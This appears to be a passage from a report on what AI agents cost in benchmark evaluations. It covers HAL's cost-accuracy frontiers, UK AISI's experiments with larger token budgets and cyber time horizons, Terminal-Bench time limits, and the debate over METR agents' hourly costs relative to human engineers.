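The exact ratios are uncertain because the Princeton team announced in October 2026 that a logging error had doubled the recorded costs and token counts of some models on this benchmark, and it had not yet corrected them. In SeeAct, Claude Sonnet 4 actually cost 4.6 times as much as GPT-5 if the error affected only Claude Sonnet 4, and 18 times as much if it affected only GPT-5, so Claude Sonnet 4 is the worse buy in both cases.

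### The agents on the frontier

GPT-5 in SeeAct and Gemini 2.0 Flash in Browser-Use are both on the Pareto frontier for this benchmark. No single agent beats o4-mini on both cost and accuracy, but o4-mini is off the frontier because HAL's researchers also compare each agent with mixtures of other agents. A buyer could send a random 95% of the tasks to GPT-5 in SeeAct and the rest to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which would cost about as much as o4-mini and solve nearly 42% of the tasks, ten percentage points more.

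Across the nine benchmarks, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier on average. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven benchmarks, and GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort were on it for four each. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it for one of eight. The researchers didn't run it on Online Mind2Web because they expected that to cost about $20,000. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one benchmark.

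Gemini 2.0 Flash probably owes most of its places on the frontier to its low price, since a very cheap agent needs only a modest score to get there. It failed 71% of the tasks on Online Mind2Web. That might be acceptable to someone who can check results cheaply and pass the failures to a better agent, but it is too unreliable to work unsupervised.

An expensive agent can be on the frontier and still be poor value. In January 2026, HAL's page *GAIA Benchmark* listed two agents on the frontier for GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. Claude Opus 4 answered 64.85% of the 165 questions correctly for $665.89, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 64.24% correctly for $122.49. Claude Opus 4 therefore cost about $543 more for one additional correct answer.

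Newer models soon made that choice irrelevant. Princeton University's *HAL* front page now lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 74.5% accuracy on GAIA for $178.20, making it cheaper and more accurate than Claude Opus 4.

The frontier moved even faster on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of published research from its code. In a harness built for this benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 had led with 51.11% at $412.42, according to HAL's page *CORE-Agent*. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 42.22% there, for $168.99. In Anthropic's harness, the same model reached 77.78% for $87.16, according to HAL's page *Claude Code*. After correcting some grading errors by hand, the Princeton team raised this score to 95.5% and declared the benchmark solved. Claude Opus 4.1, however, did worse in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent.

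These two cases support the view that high costs are a temporary problem. A buyer who found $412 too much for this kind of work could soon get a much better result for $87. They also show that a bad harness can make a model score below its ability even when the budget isn't tight. But both comparisons use a fixed set of tasks. A company that responds to cheaper agents by giving them longer tasks may spend as much as before.

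### More reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before they act. The Princeton team compared a lower and a higher setting in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21. Kapoor and colleagues write in their abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which is a little too strong because the 21 include ties.

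With high effort, for example, Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy on CORE-Bench Hard in CORE-Agent fell from 51.11% to 42.22%, while its cost rose from $412 to $510. The drop in accuracy amounts to four tasks out of 45. The researchers could afford only one run for most combinations, so they couldn't tell how much of such a difference was luck. Even if extra effort had no effect, ties and chance would produce an equal or lower score in at least half the comparisons.

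The settings were also modest. For Anthropic's models, "high" meant a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens, and OpenAI does not disclose what its settings mean. The result is a good reason not to assume that more reasoning effort is worth its cost. But it is only weak evidence that more effort hurts performance, and it doesn't show what a much larger increase would do.

### Costs from real use

The Princeton team has stopped adding new models to HAL while it works on measuring reliability, and the newest models in its tables date from late 2025. Arena (2026), a company that runs public comparisons of AI models, offers more recent figures. They come from about 1.8 million sessions with 49 models, up to 13 August 2026, in which people used agents for their own purposes.

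| Model and effort setting | Net improvement | Median cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | +12.19% | $1.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Max) | +11.95% | $3.31 |
| GPT 5.5 (xHigh) | +8.90% | $0.97 |
| GPT 5.5 (High) | +7.73% | $0.74 |
| GPT 5.5 | +6.35% | $0.43 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh) | +4.28% | $0.04 |

The frontier runs from GPT 5.6 Luna to Claude Opus 5 at High effort, which costs about 45 times as much per task. Raising the effort setting had mixed results here too. GPT 5.5 did better with each increase, but Claude Opus 5 cost nearly twice as much at Max as at High and scored slightly lower.

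Arena's users bring tasks that have no answer key, so its score combines signals such as how reliably the agent uses its tools, whether it completes the task and how well the user can steer it. Because the score doesn't measure accuracy, +12.19% doesn't mean that the agent solved 12% of its tasks, and a buyer can't divide the cost by the score to get the price of a correct result.

The unit of cost differs too. HAL reports the total cost of a fixed set of tasks. Arena divides each session into tasks, such as arranging a piece of music for the violin over four rounds of conversation, and counts at most the first three. Later tasks cost more because the history is longer, and people hold longer sessions with some models than with others, so counting every task would make a model look inefficient if people liked it enough to keep using it. However, the limit means the figures probably understate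 the cost for anyone who works in long sessions.

The median also hides expensive tasks. If nine tasks cost $1 each and a tenth costs $91, the median is $1, but the user pays $100, or $10 a task. Arena also lets readers see the frontier at the 95th percentile, which is more useful for setting a spending limit.

HAL gives every agent the same tasks, which is an advantage over Arena. If Arena's users give harder work to models they trust more, those models will look more expensive than they are. But Arena's tasks are ones that people wanted done, and its rankings change with the kind of work. GPT 5.6 Luna is competitive on coding but drops more than twenty places in the category for creative writing, learning and everyday research. Its place on the overall frontier is therefore little help to a buyer who wants an agent for that kind of work.

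### Dollars and tokens

A cost in dollars goes out of date when a provider changes its prices. OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release. At the prices HAL used, $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, a run with ten million input tokens and one million output tokens costs $28. The same run would have cost $140 at five times those prices.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommended in 2024 that evaluators report input and output token counts beside dollars, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices. HAL's pages have a tool to do this calculation. The recommendation is mainly for buyers. Researchers who compare models scientifically may prefer to leave dollars out, since they want measurements that stay the same over time and don't favour companies with economies of scale.

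Token counts are no substitute for dollar costs, though, because the price per token varies between models. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for accuracy and tokens in three of eight benchmarks, but for accuracy and dollars in only one. Each of its input tokens cost 150 times as much as one for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The reported cost depends on how the evaluator sets up the test and does the accounting. HAL's cost figures leave out the discount for recently processed text, so they probably overstate the cost of long runs.

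NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, has a distortion in the opposite direction. A model reads a whole novel once and then answers all the questions together, whereas a real user would ask them one at a time and might pay for the model to reread the novel each time. In this format, a system that retrieves only the relevant passages costs half as much as one that reads everything. When Kapoor and colleagues had both systems answer the questions separately, the retrieval system cost less than a twentieth as much, with roughly equal accuracy.

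### What the agent would do with less

Even if all these records were exact, a buyer with a tight budget would not know what to expect, because HAL's agents did not get better scores for spending less. Some agents did face limits on their number of steps. The general-purpose harness allows 200 steps per task, according to the preprint of the HAL paper (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). In one log from a web benchmark, an agent counted its steps, reached the last of 20, and submitted what it had.

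Claude Opus 4 spent an average of $4.04 per question on GAIA, but that average doesn't show how well it would do with a limit of $2 per question. It might do almost as well, because it had spent much of the money on needless checks or on questions it was going to fail anyway. Or the harness might cut it off just before it reached many of its answers. If the agent knew about the limit, it might choose a cheaper approach from the start, or give up too early. Similarly, nobody could have worked out the effect of the cap in the program-repair experiment by Nabi and colleagues from the uncapped averages.

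The frontier also doesn't show a buyer how a given agent would perform on a smaller budget, because each point on it is a different agent. Moving down from $666 to $122 on GAIA means replacing Claude Opus 4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it gives no information about how Claude Opus 4 would do on $122. Agents that used more tokens were more accurate on six of the nine benchmarks, but this doesn't show that an agent needs more tokens to do well. The more accurate agents may simply have had better models that also write more. To find out what a given agent loses when it has less to spend, an evaluator has to change the budget and run the agent again.

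## UK AISI and Terminal-Bench: what happens when the limit is raised

When an agent fails under a tight limit, raising the limit can show whether it was unable to do the task or just ran out of tokens or time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, has done this with several benchmarks, and researchers at Stanford and Cornell have done it with Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Both groups found that low limits had made some capable agents look weak, but raising the limit helped far more on some tasks than on others.

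### Five benchmarks with larger token budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks. The models cover three generations from each of two companies, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 in 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in early 2026. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The paper also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity tests with caps of 50 and 100 million tokens, bringing the total to 12 models.

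When the history of a run grew too long, the harness replaced the older parts with a summary. An agent could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs on the five main benchmarks, the harness reported whether each answer was correct and ended the run at the first fully correct one. In the other half, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. It also ended a run if the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

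The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that evaluators commonly use and the budget in this study. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, to make the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
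| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, have little to gain beyond their usual budgets. For Terminal-Bench, that is partly because the budget rose by only 37%. The 1.3-point gain is steep for such a small increase, and all six models were still improving at the cap. The measured gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post on the same research, reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between one and ten million tokens.

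The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 of its problems, so each problem counts for eight points. The gain also varied widely between models. The two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving.

Many runs ended well before the tokens ran out. When the agents got no feedback, over 90% of runs on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench ended because the agent kept repeating an answer. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of these no-feedback runs used up the whole budget. A larger budget could help those runs, but it would do little for an agent that keeps repeating an answer.

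Feedback can give such an agent a reason to try something else. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers raised the success rate by 25 points when the agents learned whether each answer was correct, and by nine points when they didn't. The larger gain is realistic for work that can be checked automatically, such as by running a program against good tests. It is much less realistic for expert questions, since a user who could check every answer would often not need to ask.

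### What newer models do with the tokens

McFadyen and colleagues split progress from one model generation to the next into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate runs. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few output tokens it needs to solve them.

Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, including a set of 71 cybersecurity tasks, and reliability improved on all but HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four of the six, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens and could hide a gain in efficiency. But the overall pattern was the same when the researchers looked only at tasks every model could solve.

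A model that can solve more tasks is little help to a buyer whose budget is too small for the newly solvable ones. A more reliable model can save money even if it is no more efficient, because doubling the success rate on a task halves its cost-of-pass. General progress therefore helps buyers on tight budgets too, though less evenly than a fall in price would. AISI adds that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

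### The cap on cyber time horizons

AISI also estimates 80% time horizons for cybersecurity work, using self-contained tasks. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates of how long the rest take.

For these estimates, AISI normally caps each task at 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026, acknowledges that the estimates therefore understate what the best models can do. AISI kept the cap to compare new models with old ones. Without it, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon for them.

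The cap lowers the horizon because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled human would need. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time, although individual tasks varied a lot. Suppose an agent needs a million tokens for each hour that an expert would take. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it fails every task longer than two and a half hours, even if it could solve them all with more tokens. Its measured horizon then depends on how many tokens it uses per hour of human work, so a more capable agent that used tokens at the same rate would do no better.

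When AISI raised the cap to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the time horizon for frontier models rose from about two hours to about 14. The estimate for one recent model rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours. The 14-hour figure is rough because it extrapolates beyond AISI's longest task, which takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. However, the increase is far too large for extrapolation alone to explain.

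For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a horizon doubled every 4.7 months under the lower cap, it would double every 2.9 months under the higher one. AISI's result suggests that a fixed cap can distort the slope of a trend as well as individual horizons, even if the tasks and models stay the same. This is a concern for METR's trend, because METR's Thomas Kwa trusts its slope more than any single horizon.

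Progress was still fast under the tight cap of 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons under this cap had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a two-hour horizon would grow to 14 hours in about 13 months, with no increase in the token budget. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt under the cap. A buyer with a fixed token budget can therefore expect rapid improvement, but will still fall further behind someone with 20 times as many tokens.

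### What a larger cyber budget costs

Large token budgets can be inexpensive. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that about 8% of its tasks could be solved only by raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

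AISI also tests models on much longer exercises in simulated company networks. One of these, called The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI's hardest network so far is Zero Energy. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't describe the public versions. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median cost as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

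A spending cap of $168 would have turned about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes into failures, since half the runs cost at least that much. An evaluator with such a cap might have reported that the model was unreliable. The newer model also did the same job on this network for 61% less.

### Time limits in Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with a limit on running time. The tasks' contributors set these limits based on their own use of resources. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audits both the defects in the tasks and the effect of the limits.

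The researchers found defects in 28 tasks and released a repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Some tasks had allowed too little time, memory or processing power even for the known correct solution. They raised whichever limit was too low, typically to at least one and a half times what the solution and its tests needed. This makes a task possible, but an agent that has to find the solution may still run out of time.

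On the repaired version, over half of all failed attempts ended because time ran out. The share was 68% with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and 18% with Gemini CLI, Google's. This isn't a clean comparison of harnesses, because different models ran in each. A timeout also doesn't always cause a failure. The graders checked whatever the agent had left behind, and 11.8% of the timed-out attempts passed. Others would presumably have failed with any amount of time. (The breakdown also leaves out roughly 27% of the original attempts, in which something other than the agent, such as a crashed server, had gone wrong.)

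Buchanan and colleagues reran some of the agents with limits up to 32 times as long to see how much the time mattered. At 32 times the original limit, a 15-minute task would allow eight hours. Agents could stop as soon as they finished.

The biggest change was in the comparison between Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and Terminus-2, the benchmark's simple baseline harness. At the standard time limits, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2. With the longer limits, that gap almost disappeared. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to five, so about five-sixths of it was due to the time limits.

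The original result is still correct. Codex was faster, and a programmer waiting for a repair would be right to prefer it, though a company that leaves agents running overnight might not care. But it would be wrong to conclude from the standard scores that GPT 5.4 can't solve those tasks in Terminus-2.

Longer limits removed most of Codex's lead, but the repairs also changed the rankings. GLM 5.1, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, solved eight more tasks on the repaired version and overtook GPT 5.4, whose result hardly changed. More time could not have had the same effect on tasks whose graders were rejecting correct answers. In five tasks, success rates rose from at most 15% to over 50% after the researchers fixed this problem. GLM 5.1 also used far less time and fewer tokens than the other agents, but it ran in Claude Code and they ran in Terminus-2, so the harness may explain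 some of the difference.

At the longest limits, few timeouts remained except among the small Qwen 3.5 models. Most of the remaining failures were on tasks that the agents could not solve in the tested setup. The curves for the smaller open models flattened at a lower level than those for the stronger agents. A company using one of these smaller models could complete some additional tasks by allowing more time, but it would eventually need a better model or perhaps a better harness.

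### Testing for danger and testing for readiness

The right limit depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator testing whether a model could help with a serious cyberattack should raise the budget until the score levels off or the cost exceeds what any plausible attacker would pay. AISI is developing a version of the first stopping rule, which it calls a "minimum informative budget", based on whether more compute still lets the model solve new tasks.

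The second rule is harder to apply because it requires a guess about the attacker. A government can afford far more than a lone criminal, and prices may fall while a model is in use. If a run costs $5,000 today and the price falls by 90%, someone with $500 can afford it. The problem is more pressing for open models, because their developers can't withdraw them after release. The Decoder reports that open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones and cost a fraction as much to run.

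Low-budget results still matter in tests for dangerous capabilities because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, they indicate what attackers with few resources could do. A capability that costs $1 million to use may be within reach of a few governments, while almost anyone can use one that costs $50.

A company that wants to know whether an agent is ready for a job should instead test it with that job's budget. Suppose the company can spend $2 on each customer request. If an agent solves 90% of requests at $20 each but 40% at $2, the company should expect it to solve 40%, unless it decides that better results are worth a larger budget. Testing at $20 would overstate the agent's readiness, while testing at 20 cents could lead the company to reject an agent that would do well at $2.

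Besides budget, tests for danger and tests for readiness differ in how they should treat repeated attempts. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, and an agent with a 30% success rate will probably provide one within ten attempts. A company that gives the same agent ten different jobs can expect seven failures. A test for danger can therefore reasonably count the best of several attempts, but a test for readiness should report how often a single attempt works, or include the cost of retries and checks.

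AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run used its full allowance, a success would take 40 million tokens on average at the lower limit and 167 million at the higher one. An attacker who doesn't mind failed attempts would save money with the lower limit, but a 5% success rate would probably be useless to a company at any price. These averages assume that retrying works, though, and some of AISI's tasks were never solved with fewer than 10 million tokens. For those, an attacker would have to pay for long runs.

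AISI's tests can also overstate the danger to a well-defended company. AISI notes that its earlier simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model with a large token budget could make unlimited mistakes. A real attacker may have plenty of money but only a few chances before someone notices, and those chances are an in-task resource that extra tokens can't replace. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests, which would reduce this problem.

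### One curve for both purposes

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance over a range of budgets instead of a single score. A government could then look at the high end of the curve and a company could look at the score for its own budget, so evaluators wouldn't have to agree on one correct limit. One set of long runs would serve both, because the evaluator can read the scores at lower budgets from the same runs.

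Such a curve works well for judging danger if it extends far enough, but it has some weaknesses for judging readiness because of how McFadyen and colleagues calculate it. Their curve for a run on a pass-or-fail task is zero until the agent first submits a correct answer, then stays at one even if the agent later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When the agent gets no feedback, this credits it with answers that it didn't recognise as correct. When the researchers counted only the first or only the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where agents often reached a good answer and then made it worse. A company that receives only the final answer needs a curve based on final answers, which might show that a smaller budget gives better results.

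The low end of the curve also comes from agents that had plenty of tokens, so it reliably predicts performance under a low token limit only if agents would work the same way when they knew about the limit.

The choice of resource also matters. A curve of scores against tokens doesn't help predict the Terminal-Bench results, where a slow harness lost 20 points because of the time limit. It also can't predict how an agent would manage a shop's cash or a fixed number of queries.

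A company could check whether a published curve applies to its own work without measuring a new one. It could run a sample of its tasks at its real budget, tell the agent about the limit if it plans to do so in practice, and grade only the final answers. If the result is close to the curve at that budget, the curve is probably a fair guide to how the agent would perform with a somewhat larger or smaller budget. If the result is much lower, the company should trust its own runs.

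## The dispute over what METR's measured agents cost per hour

METR's time horizons have grown quickly, but the agents behind them also use far more computation per task than earlier agents did. If developers get longer horizons mainly by spending more, agents may be able to do a job long before they are worth paying to do it. A company with a fixed budget would then have to wait to use them, perhaps longer with each generation of models.

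Higher bills don't prove this, because longer tasks also cost more when people do them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) credits Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with the point that an agent's cost matters relative to the human's. Suppose one agent costs $5 for a task that takes a person one hour, and its successor costs $50 for a task that takes a person ten hours. The agent's cost and the human's have both risen tenfold, so the successor is as good a deal. At $500, it would be a much worse one. The dispute is therefore about an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of running it on a task divided by the time a skilled human would need.

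### Ord's hourly prices

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the agents' hourly costs from a chart in METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that shows how each agent's time horizon grows with the amount it may spend per task. He couldn't simply divide each agent's total spending by its time horizon, because under METR's generous limits some totals include far more waste than others.

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so each hourly rate is a straight diagonal line. A one-hour horizon for $10 and a ten-hour horizon for $100 both lie on the line for $10 an hour. For each agent, Ord found the lowest hourly rate whose line touches the agent's curve, and called the point where they touch the agent's sweet spot. Before that point, the horizon grows proportionally faster than the spending, and after it, more slowly. He placed the start of the plateau where 10% more money adds only 1%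 to the horizon, and admitted that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

An agent's hourly cost can be many times higher near the plateau than at the sweet spot.

| Agent | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 (start of the plateau) |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (90-minute tasks) |

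The human software engineers in the chart cost about $120 an hour. By Ord's reading, GPT-5 therefore cost as much as a human engineer on two-hour tasks, and o3 at its full horizon cost nearly three times as much as a human engineer.

GPT-5's returns diminish quickly. Multiplying the hourly rates by the task lengths gives a budget of about $10 per task for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour horizon. The extra $230 adds 75 minutes, which works out to $184 per additional hour. A buyer who looked only at the two-hour horizon's average of $120 per hour would underestimate the cost of those added minutes.

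Ord also found that agents with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at the plateau. He considered this moderate evidence that rising spending drives part of METR's trend. If so, real-world use of agents would lag further and further behind their measured horizons.

Ord pointed out serious weaknesses in his data. The chart covered only a few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date. Some agents did not answer until the budget had almost run out, so their curves look flat and then jump. The prices were the biggest problem, because METR had apparently estimated the costs of GPT-5 and o3 from those of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower. Without these two models, there is much less sign of a rising trend.

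### The price of failing half the time

An agent fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon, and the buyer pays for those too. Cost-of-pass accounts for this by dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If GPT-5 used the whole $240 on every attempt at a two-hour task, its cost-of-pass would be 240 / 0.5 = $480, twice the $240 a human would charge. An agent that succeeds half the time is therefore worth using only if an attempt costs less than half what a human would charge, even if checking its work costs nothing.

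Retrying would often waste money, because GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the METR tasks near its horizon. A buyer could instead let the agent try once and hire a human if it fails. This would cost an average of $240 + 0.5 × $240 = $360, which is less than $480 but more than the $240 cost of hiring the human at the start.

All of this depends on GPT-5 spending the full $240, but in METR's chart that figure is the most the agent may spend on a task. An agent that finishes early costs less.

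### The reply: about 3% of the human price

One of Ord's critics made a new estimate of the agents' costs from METR's published records of individual runs. The critic estimated each run's cost from its token count and the model's prices, then divided that by the cost of a human doing the same task. For each model, the critic took the median of this ratio across successful runs on tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. For current frontier models, the median was roughly 3% of the human cost, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

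GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Ord's method implies that a horizon in that range requires a budget of more than $10 per task. The two figures differ because METR fits a single curve to an agent's results on tasks of all lengths. When GPT-5 completes an eight-hour task, the fitted horizon rises a little but stays far below eight hours. The critic found that most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon above $10 per task came from tasks that take people four to 16 hours. Ord's method in effect divides the price of completing a long task by a much shorter horizon.

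The critic calculates that this overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. An error that varies so much could also create a false trend or hide a real one.

Even runs at the expensive end of the curve may be worth the money. At $120 an hour, a $100 run that completes an eight-hour task replaces $960 of human work. The run looks expensive only if one divides the $100 by a two-hour horizon instead of the task's eight hours.

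METR's 2025 paper also supports the lower estimates. In it, Kwa and colleagues priced human work at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer divided by 2,000 working hours. More than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human would have cost. Kwa and colleagues concluded that agents could cost a good deal more to run and still compete with human experts, whereas Ord worried that they already cost too much.

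The critic's figures also have weaknesses. METR's data didn't separate input from output tokens for most models, so the critic assumed roughly equal numbers of each. METR also ran the models in different harnesses, which can change the cost. The resulting errors would still have to be very large to turn 3% into 100%. The critic also used more and newer models than Ord did. The critic's estimate is much better evidence of the typical cost of a successful run than Ord's is.

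### Failed runs

But a buyer also pays for failed runs, and neither the 3% nor METR's 80% figure includes them. In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts ten two-hour tasks with a cap of $100 each, completing six for $2 each and failing four. If it gives up on each failure after $4, the total bill is $28, or $4.67 per completed task. If it continues to the cap on each failure, the bill is $412, or $68.67 per completed task, which is 29% of the human price of $240. In both cases, the median successful run costs less than 1% of the human price.

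When the critic included failed runs, the median rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are expensive, but hardly changed for most other models. The small change for those models is only partly reassuring, because the median over all ten runs in the example is $2 whether each failure costs $4 or $100.

Another of the critic's calculations accounts for failures better. The critic estimated the length of the longest tasks that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within a cost cap, set at a fixed fraction of the human cost, from 1/4 down to 1/32. This affordable horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months since 2024, almost regardless of the cap, although tight caps excluded some models and lowered the horizons of others.

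A cap limits the cost of failures as well as successes. If an agent succeeds on half its attempts and each attempt is capped at 1/32 of the human cost, its cost-of-pass is at most 1/16 of the human cost, or about 6%, if retries are independent. Even without retries, a buyer who tries the agent once and hires a human only if it fails pays on average at most 1/32 + 1/2, or 53%, of the human cost. For tasks like METR's, this is strong evidence against the view that agents became capable only by becoming unaffordable.

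It is weaker evidence of how an agent would behave on a small budget, because the critic applied the caps afterwards to runs in which the agents had plenty of tokens.

### The cost of checking

When tokens are this cheap, checking an agent's work can cost more than the run itself. In their experiment with issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues also found that the code's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score each run, while outside contractors took eight. At $143.61 an hour, 3.5 minutes cost about $8.40, more than six times the $1.29 median cost of a successful GPT-5 run.

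For long tasks, this hardly matters. If every attempt cost $1.29 plus $8.40 for a review, and half succeeded, a correct solution would cost about $19, while a human would charge $215 for 90 minutes of work.

For short tasks, the cost of checking an agent's work can decide whether the agent is worth using. One of the issues took a maintainer five minutes, worth about $12, and a contractor 81 minutes, worth about $194. If the agent succeeded half the time and each review cost $8.40, the reviews alone would cost $16.80 per correct solution. The agent would be a bargain compared with the contractor, but it would cost more than the maintainer even if its tokens were free. This example is a little unfair to the agent, because easier issues were generally quicker to review. METR's human times come from newcomers like the contractor, so they make agents look cheaper than they would to a company whose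 own staff know the code.

Scoring a solution is also less work than repairing it. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models attempted tasks from Epoch's own work in November 2026, and none met its standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest public models. If an employee has to spend an hour fixing the result of a $2 run, the buyer pays for that hour of skilled work as well as the run.

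### Why the same score gets cheaper and the best score dearer

Ord's analysis has another limitation that better cost data would not fix. All the models he considered were state of the art when they came out, as Epoch AI points out, so his figures leave out how much cheaper the same ability becomes later.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess fell about 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives an example from the same research. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004, roughly 725 times cheaper in under 18 months. This is an extreme case, since a 13-fold yearly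 fall would make it about 47 times cheaper over 18 months.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over a similar period, the cost of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

Both trends are possible because they concern different quantities. Developers can lower the cost of reaching a fixed score by replacing a large model with a smaller one trained to imitate it, teaching models to reason more briefly, and using better chips. Epoch AI gives the example of FrontierMath, on which o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell by about two-thirds.

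Developers can use the same savings to pursue a higher score. Gundlach and colleagues suppose that the price of computation falls tenfold, but raising the best score by one percentage point takes 100 times as much computation. The new record then costs ten times what the old one did, even though matching the old record now costs only a tenth as much.

Recent models show the same pattern. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, listed Claude Fable 5 at $2.75 per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point lower for $1.04, so the extra point cost $1.71 per task. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra matched the newer Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of its cost per task. Astra also scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for it.

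How much progress comes from higher spending seems to depend on the kind of work. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best scores on GPQA Diamond grew 48% faster than scores at a fixed cost. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the best scores grew only 12% faster, though Gundlach and colleagues had little data for this benchmark. The smaller difference fits the critic's finding that tight caps barely slow the growth of horizons on METR's mostly software tasks.

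### How long a buyer would have to wait

Falling prices make the dispute less important for forecasts, even if Ord's high estimates are right. At $350 an hour and a 50% success rate, o3 would cost $700 per hour of completed work, or 5.8 times the human rate of $120. If the price of the same ability fell 13-fold a year, it would match the human rate in about eight months, or in about 13 months if it fell fivefold a year.

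Ord's more serious claim is that hourly costs rise as the horizon increases. If a later agent cost 58 times as much as a human when it first reached a new horizon, the wait would grow to between 19 and 30 months. Forecasts for useful work would then fall further behind METR's trend, as Ord suggested. The critic's data show no such rise so far.

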